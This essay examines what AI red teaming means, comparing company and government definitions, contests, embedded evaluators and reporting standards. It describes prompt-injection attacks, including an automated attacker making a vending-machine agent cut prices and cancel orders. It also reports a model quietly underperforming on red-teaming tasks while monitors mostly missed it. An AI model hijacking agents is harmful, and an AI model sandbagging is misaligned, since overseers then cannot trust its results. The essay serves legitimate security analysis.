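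A test on a real product is more informative about whole attacks. GPT-Red attacked a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, after receiving a description of the system and practising on a simulation. It achieved all three assigned goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. This resembles ML red teaming more than most automated tests do, because the attacks had practical consequences in a working system. But somebody had to build the simulation and decide which thefts and disruptions were worth attempting.

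OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a model it had released a few weeks earlier. On the company's hardest test of one type of prompt injection, GPT-5.6 failed a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months before. It failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's own attacks of that type, and it did not lose ordinary abilities or refuse legitimate requests more often. The lower failure rates are good evidence that the training worked against attackers like GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it would work against a criminal with different methods, since GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red's attacks.

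Automated attackers also tend to repeat themselves. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that they often learn a fairly small set of tactics, much as the question-writing model in the 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues kept writing about invisibility. To counter this, the researchers showed the attacker its earlier attempts and rewarded it for attacks that both worked and differed from them. OpenAI's varied defenders serve a similar purpose, but neither method guarantees that the attacker will find a tactic that matters to a real criminal.

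GPT-Red also has gaps. It is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and has limited ability to hide instructions in images, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). OpenAI says human testers will continue to cover both. The first gap matters for the webmail service, where a fraudster might exchange several emails with a victim before asking for anything.

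A team that uses a general-purpose model as its attacker has to check that the model is performing at its full ability. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, including red teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. One way to check is to plant a known weakness in a test copy of the product. If the automated attacker misses it, its failure to find other weaknesses is little evidence that the product is secure.

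Fabian advises red teams to build their own attacking agents gradually. A team might automate reconnaissance in one exercise and movement through a network in the next, then connect the parts. Fabian expects attacking agents to reach their goals before an analyst has read the alert, so using one in an exercise could show the blue team how little time it has to respond.

For the webmail service, an agent could write thousands of fraudulent emails overnight, send them to test accounts and record which ones got through the filter. People would still have to decide that the fraud gang was the attacker worth imitating, judge whether a customer would believe the messages, and stop the exercise if it threatened real mail. Afterwards, someone would have to ask the analyst who dismissed the alert why they did so.

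## Competing definitions, tried on borderline cases

Google defines red teaming as end-to-end adversarial simulation, which excludes much of what other organisations call red teaming. Microsoft, the US government and the European Union use the term more broadly, though not in the same way. People can therefore agree on what testers did and still disagree about whether it was red teaming.

### Official and company definitions

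Microsoft's red team aims to emulate real attacks on whole products, which sounds much like Google's approach. But Bullwinkel and colleagues say their framework "does not assume adversarial intent". A tester may imitate a scammer or an ordinary chatbot user who encounters a failure by accident. They think harmful output is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose, and that most research neglects accidental failures.

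In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that defined AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort" that looks for an AI system's flaws and vulnerabilities, often with the developers' cooperation and under controlled conditions. The order also said that dedicated red teams usually did this work using adversarial methods, and it gave examples of flaws, from discriminatory outputs to risks of misuse. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reproduce the full wording in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and count eight mentions of red teaming in the order.

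President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but NIST's online glossary still uses part of its definition. The entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* repeats the first sentence and omits the second, so it doesn't mention an adversary. Under this definition, a company that methodically checked its chatbot for arithmetic mistakes would be red teaming.

Another part of the US government, the cybersecurity agency CISA, has a different definition. Its blog post *AI Red Teaming*, by Spring and Bawa, defines red teaming as the "third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". By that wording, Google's and Microsoft's teams aren't red teaming when they test their employers' products.

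European law mostly uses the term "adversarial testing". Article 55 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document it. Annex XI, which lists the technical documents they must keep, mentions red teaming only as an example of such testing. The testers may be internal or external, and Recital 114 describes the external option as "independent external testing".

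*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, uses "red-teaming" in two senses and defines neither. The chapter lists it with benchmarks and sets of questions as a way to evaluate a model. In an appendix on security, the term means testing whether an intruder could get into the company's network or buildings, which is classic red teaming.

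The security rules also include something close to a threat model. A company must specify which attackers it intends to keep out, and the glossary describes one kind in detail: a group comparable to ten experienced professionals that has several months, up to a million euros and no existing access to the company. The drafters avoided the phrase "threat modelling" when writing about AI risks because it already had a specific meaning in cybersecurity, but they used "red-teaming", which also had one.

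### Four criteria

The definitions differ on whether somebody plays an adversary, whether the target is a whole system or only a model, whether the testers pursue a goal an attacker would have, and whether they are independent of the people whose work they test.

| Definition | Simulated adversary | Whole system | Attacker's goal | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | Required | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
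| **Microsoft** | Optional | Preferred, but the team also tests models | Optional | Not mentioned |
| **2023 executive order** | Usual | An "AI system" | Not required | Often works with the developers |
| **NIST glossary** | Not mentioned | An "AI system" | Not required | Often works with the developers |
| **CISA** | Not mentioned | "AI systems" | Not required | Required |
| **EU AI Act** | Adversarial methods | Not required; the duty concerns models | Not required | Optional |

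Unlike the other three criteria, independence affects how far to trust a result, whatever method the testers used. It is also a matter of degree. An internal team can be quite independent if it answers to someone outside the programme it challenges, as the Defense Science Board recommended for military red teams.

The next table applies the criteria to five cases that somebody has called red teaming, or might.

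| Case | Simulated adversary | Whole system | Attacker's goal | Independence | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DEF CON, 2023** | Loosely | No | Rarely | Outside volunteers | Public adversarial testing |
| **Gray Swan's contest, October 2026** | Yes | Partly, in simulation | Yes | Outsiders, with prizes from AI companies | Adversarial testing with some features of red teaming |
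| **Microsoft's user in distress** | No | Chatbot only | No | Internal team | Safety testing by role play |
| **Microsoft's old video software** | Yes, but a generic one | Yes | Partly | Internal team | Penetration test |
| **Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI** | Not necessarily | Can cover the whole company | Not necessarily | Outsiders, with limits on what they publish | Audit |

### Two public contests

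The White House co-hosted the 2023 event at DEF CON, where participants attacked eight language models from several companies. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, one challenge was to get a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem, and another was to make it reveal a fake credit card number. Feffer and colleagues report that people at such live events could complete only one task, which took about 30 to 50 minutes.

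The credit card challenge comes closest to a real attack, because a thief would want the number. But nobody had to find out where a real company keeps its customers' card details or whether its chatbot could access them. The maths challenge doesn't need an attacker. CSET compares this kind of work to stress testing software and notes that some of the organisers admitted their use of "red teaming" was ambiguous.

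Other definitions would include the event. It fits the definition in the executive order that Biden signed two months later, because it was a structured effort to find flaws, in a controlled environment, with the developers' help. It also fits CISA's definition, because the testers came from outside the companies.

The organisers made the next year's event more rigorous. Participants tested one model and reported any behaviour that significantly violated its published description. They also had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce the failure, and judges spent the weekend checking the reports. These changes made the event better adversarial testing but no more like an attack. After talking to people at the conference, CSET (2024) concluded that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for testing a model with prompts. It considers attacks on the software around a model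 a separate kind of test, and says that neither can replace the other.

Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, relaunched its public contest on 20 October 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes. Contestants try to hijack AI agents with prompt injections, for example in a web page or forum post that an agent reads during a task. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November.

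This contest is closer to ML red teaming than the DEF CON event was. The contestants play a recognisable attacker, who controls what the agent reads but not the agent itself. The agents can also act, though only in a simulated environment. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that setting up these attacks takes far more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer in the original contest, which began in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne.

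A real criminal would also have to attract agents to the page, avoid the people defending those agents, and turn a hijacked agent into money. Contestants are competing for prizes, so they can spend days on an attack that would never earn a criminal money. Gray Swan monitors the agents mainly to make sure that none escapes from the simulation, whereas a blue team would be trying to catch the attacker. It also requires a person to supervise each agent, and bans anyone who ignores one that misbehaves.

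The contestants are outsiders, but some of the companies that fund the prizes are Gray Swan's customers. Gray Swan therefore has some reason to please those sponsors, though a sponsor that wants to improve its models also benefits when contestants succeed.

US officials call such contests red teaming. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, describes them as a unique way to assess how well AI systems resist people trying to break them. They are probably better at this than fixed test sets because contestants can invent new attacks, but they don't test whether a company's own staff would notice one.

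### A user in distress and an old video program

Google's definition excludes Microsoft's conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user in distress, because nobody in them is attacking anything. The conversations also fit awkwardly into Microsoft's own framework. Bullwinkel and colleagues record "Defense Evasion" where a security team would list the stages of an attack, although a person who tells a chatbot about wanting to harm themselves isn't trying to evade any defence.

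It makes practical sense to give this work to a red team, whose members are used to staying in character through a long conversation and are likely to think of situations that the chatbot's developers didn't. But an attacker keeps pushing until the worst possible reply appears. A tester who does this while playing a distressed user may find a serious failure but will misjudge how often real users would meet it. The tests belong in a safety programme whatever they are called, though "role play with vulnerable users" would describe them more clearly than "red teaming".

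The case of the old video software raises the opposite problem, because it was clearly an attack but had nothing to do with machine learning. Microsoft's testers used a malicious video file to exploit an outdated copy of FFmpeg in an AI product. The flaw was a server-side request forgery, which lets outsiders make a server send requests that they couldn't send themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the attack using only techniques from ATT&CK, the catalogue of conventional attacks, and none from ATLAS, its counterpart for AI.

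Google's definition doesn't exclude the attack for this reason, since an ML red team may reach its goal without touching the model. But the investigation concentrated on outdated components, and its attacker had no stated aim beyond wider access to the system, so it is closer to a penetration test of an AI product. If the testers had set out to steal a particular customer's videos and had used the flaw along the way, the attack would have been part of a red team exercise.

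Who tested the product mattered more to its owners than what the testing was called. A team that took "AI red teaming" to mean typing prompts would never have looked at the video software.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people. Instead, outsiders examine the information and publish their conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with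 METR and three other organisations. OpenAI kept a right to redact confidential information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. That question doesn't require anyone to play an attacker, so the work is closer to an audit than to red teaming, even when the evaluators work inside the company. CISA's definition might still include it, because METR is a third party and treats the speed of AI research as a question about risk.

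The arrangement also shows how hard it is to say whether an evaluator is independent. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Samwald and colleagues also require evaluators to reach their conclusions free from the company's control. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

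METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. This is a serious limitation because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

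These evaluators could also run a red team exercise. With access like an employee's, they would be well placed to imitate a dishonest insider, which an outside contestant at DEF CON or in Gray Swan's arena can't easily do.

### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied what people meant by "AI red teaming" in practice. They used public reports to examine six exercises: the 2023 DEF CON event and tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude. They also classified 104 research papers and read the public comments that NIST had requested on the subject.

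The six exercises had little in common. Some organisations tested once, while others used the first round to decide what to examine next. The testers were selected experts, members of the public or other language models. Crowdworkers usually had less than an hour per task, but two exercises with experts ran for six or seven months before the model's release. People with little time tended to return to whatever harm was easiest to produce, so harder kinds of attack may have gone untested.

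Only three of the six exercises led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour. None of the organisations published the full cost, and none decided against releasing its model, although every exercise found problems. Releasing the models may have been reasonable if the developers fixed the problems, but the reports often gave too little detail to tell. Feffer and colleagues also point to a conflict of interest: an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, while an external team willing to recommend it usually lacks the power to enforce it.

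The papers also varied in their methods of attack. In 20 of them, people attacked models by hand, and in 42 they had help from other AI models. Another 14 used automated searches that altered a prompt until it worked, and 28 targeted a particular part of a model or its training. Some researchers assumed that the attacker could only type prompts, while others assumed that the attacker had access to the training data.

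Feffer and colleagues also sorted the papers by type of harm. They found 69 that dealt only with "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, whose definition people dispute. Another 19 dealt only with "consentive" risks, such as leaks of private data, which they believe everyone considers unacceptable. They conclude that researchers spend too much effort on the disputed harms. The categories are less distinct than these figures suggest, though. Feffer and colleagues count phishing material as never acceptable, yet a company might want a fake phishing email to train its staff. They acknowledge that real risks lie on a spectrum.

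They conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk would "verge on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They object to companies and regulators who use a vaguely defined activity to answer every concern about a model's safety, but they don't say the exercises were useless.

The study is better evidence for this objection than for any claim about how companies usually test. Feffer and colleagues found the six exercises by searching for reports and news stories, and they acknowledge that companies may do much more in private. All six date from 2023 or earlier, before AI agents were common. They searched for papers using "jailbreak" as well as "red-teaming", so some of the variety comes from their choice to include work whose authors may not have called it red teaming.

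The comments to NIST are stronger evidence that the vagueness was a real problem, because even companies with red-teaming experience asked for a clearer definition and practical guidance. Feffer and colleagues also cite a survey in which 98 percent of respondents agreed that leading AI laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. That result is hard to interpret because the respondents may have had quite different exercises in mind.

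According to Gillespie and colleagues, a company might prefer to leave the term vague because red teaming reassures the public, governments and investors. Companies often mention it when they launch a product. For example, OpenAI featured its red teaming prominently on the page that announced its video generator Sora in 2024.

### Red teaming the decisions around a model

Majumdar and colleagues object that red teams usually arrive too late. By the time there is a model to attack, the company has already decided what the product is for, which data to use and how much authority to give the model. They want red teams to question these decisions too, so they propose working at two levels.

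Macro-level, or system, red teaming covers a product's whole life in seven stages. For each stage, the table gives a question a team might ask about the webmail service's phishing filter.

| Stage | Question about the phishing filter |
|---|---|
| **Inception** | Does the company need a language model, or would stricter sender checks work better? |
| **Design** | What happens to a message when the model is unsure, and can the customer overrule it? |
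| **Data** | Which customers' languages are missing from the examples of phishing? |
| **Development** | Could someone tamper with outside software that the developers rely on? |
| **Deployment** | Will mail still arrive if an update to the filter fails? |
| **Maintenance** | Would anyone notice if the filter slowly got worse as phishers changed their methods? |
| **Retirement** | Who will delete the customers' emails from the old training data and its backups? |

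Micro-level red teaming, or model red teaming, looks for the limits of a model's abilities, unusual inputs that produce unexpected behaviour, and dangers that could appear after release. Majumdar and colleagues borrow their list of 12 strategies and 35 techniques for this level from an interview study of people who attack language models.

Findings at each level are supposed to inform work at the other. If model testers find that white text can change the filter's answer, the system team should reconsider whether that answer should decide what reaches the inbox. If the system team learns that many new customers write in Portuguese, the model testers should write phishing emails in Portuguese.

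Most of the questions in the table would not come up in an exercise that simulates a fraud gang, because a simulated criminal has no reason to ask whether the company needs the model or who will delete the data. Majumdar and colleagues are therefore right that adversary simulation leaves important decisions unexamined. Their approach also brings in lawyers, managers and specialists in the product's field, who may see problems that a technical team would miss.

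However, few of these questions need a red team. Design reviews, audits and ordinary risk management already cover many of them, at least in well-run companies. The proposal revives the military job of challenging the plan and has the same main weakness, that almost any sensible criticism could count as red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues don't test whether their approach finds more problems than existing reviews do. They also acknowledge that it would be hard to coordinate and needs tools nobody has built yet, and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to AI.

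### The case for a broad term

Feffer and colleagues think red teaming may be valuable as a "big-tent idea". A broad term brings together security specialists, social scientists and people who study language models, who might otherwise work separately. The same Microsoft team that posed as a distressed user to a chatbot also found the old video software. Under a strict definition, Microsoft might have given these jobs to different departments or not assigned them at all.

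Spring and Bawa's view of software also supports a broad approach. They point out that safety was a concern in software long before AI. In the 1980s, software flaws in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths without any attacker being involved. Spring and Bawa want AI evaluators to examine both accidents and attacks, using methods that software testers have developed over four decades. This is a good argument for testing both, though a company could do so without calling all of it red teaming.

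A narrow test can still find real faults. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. CSET criticised the 2023 DEF CON event for its focus on prompts, but still valued it as a way to teach the public why AI needs more thorough testing. Fredrikson says models have become much harder to jailbreak since Gray Swan's first contest, when clever contestants could usually break even the best-defended ones within about a day. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and developers had many other reasons to improve their models, but repeated attacks from outsiders probably helped.

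These are good reasons to keep doing every kind of testing, and using the term "red teaming" loosely does little harm when it only names a department or a contest. The risk is greater when a company offers the term as evidence that a product is safe, because customers and regulators will then base decisions on it.

### What "red teamed" leaves out

Suppose a small law firm wants an AI assistant to read its clients' emails, summarise them and draft replies. The developer's safety report says, "We red teamed the model extensively before release." The partners know that banks hire red teams to break in, so they assume somebody has posed as a criminal, emailed the assistant hidden instructions and tried to make it forward confidential documents. On that assumption, they buy the assistant and connect it to every mailbox.

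Ten contractors sent the model 1,000 messages in English, asking for hateful or dangerous text. The model broke its rules 12 times. The developer retrained it, and the contractors found no violations when they tried again. They tested the model without access to a mailbox, and nobody tried hidden instructions.

The developer's sentence is true under NIST's definition, and the testing was worth doing. But it gives the law firm almost no evidence about the risk that matters most to it. A more useful report would have said:

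> Ten contractors sent the model 1,000 single messages in English, asking for hateful or dangerous text. We did not connect it to email or test it against hidden instructions.

This version is hardly longer, and it would have warned the partners to arrange another test or keep the assistant away from confidential mail.

Feffer and colleagues propose that a red-teaming report should state, at minimum, what resources the exercise used, whether it succeeded by measures set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations the model went through. Samwald and colleagues ask for more in the reports developers send to the EU's AI Office. These reports must explain how the developer ran and scored each evaluation and what access and resources the testers had. They must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation,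 which makes it harder for a developer to show only flattering ones.

Neither list requires a report to say plainly whom the testers imitated. Combining the lists with the four criteria gives a fuller set of things that a report should state:

- **Target:** the version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and any tools, data or accounts connected to it
- **Adversary:** whom the testers imitated and what that person could do, or a plain statement that they imitated nobody
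- **Goal:** what would count as success, and whether the testers decided this before they began
- **Testers:** their expertise, who paid them, and who could change or withhold their findings
- **Resources:** the time, money, computing power and access that they had
- **Results:** the methods they tried, the number of attempts and successes for each, and how they judged success
- **Gaps:** important risks, languages and parts of the product that they did not test
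- **Response:** what the developer changed, and whether anyone repeated the attacks afterwards
- **Redactions:** what kind of information is missing, and whether the conclusions depend on it

Feffer and colleagues want reports to identify significant risks that the testers knowingly left out, so that customers can judge whether the exercise is relevant to their own use. The law firm could have found its problem from that list alone.

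A developer sometimes can't publish the exact wording of a successful attack because it may help criminals, especially if the developer hasn't fixed the weakness. But the report can usually still give the type of attack, how often it worked and what the developer did about it. Feffer and colleagues consider costs fairly low-risk to publish, and publishing them would help outside groups work out whether they could afford a similar test.
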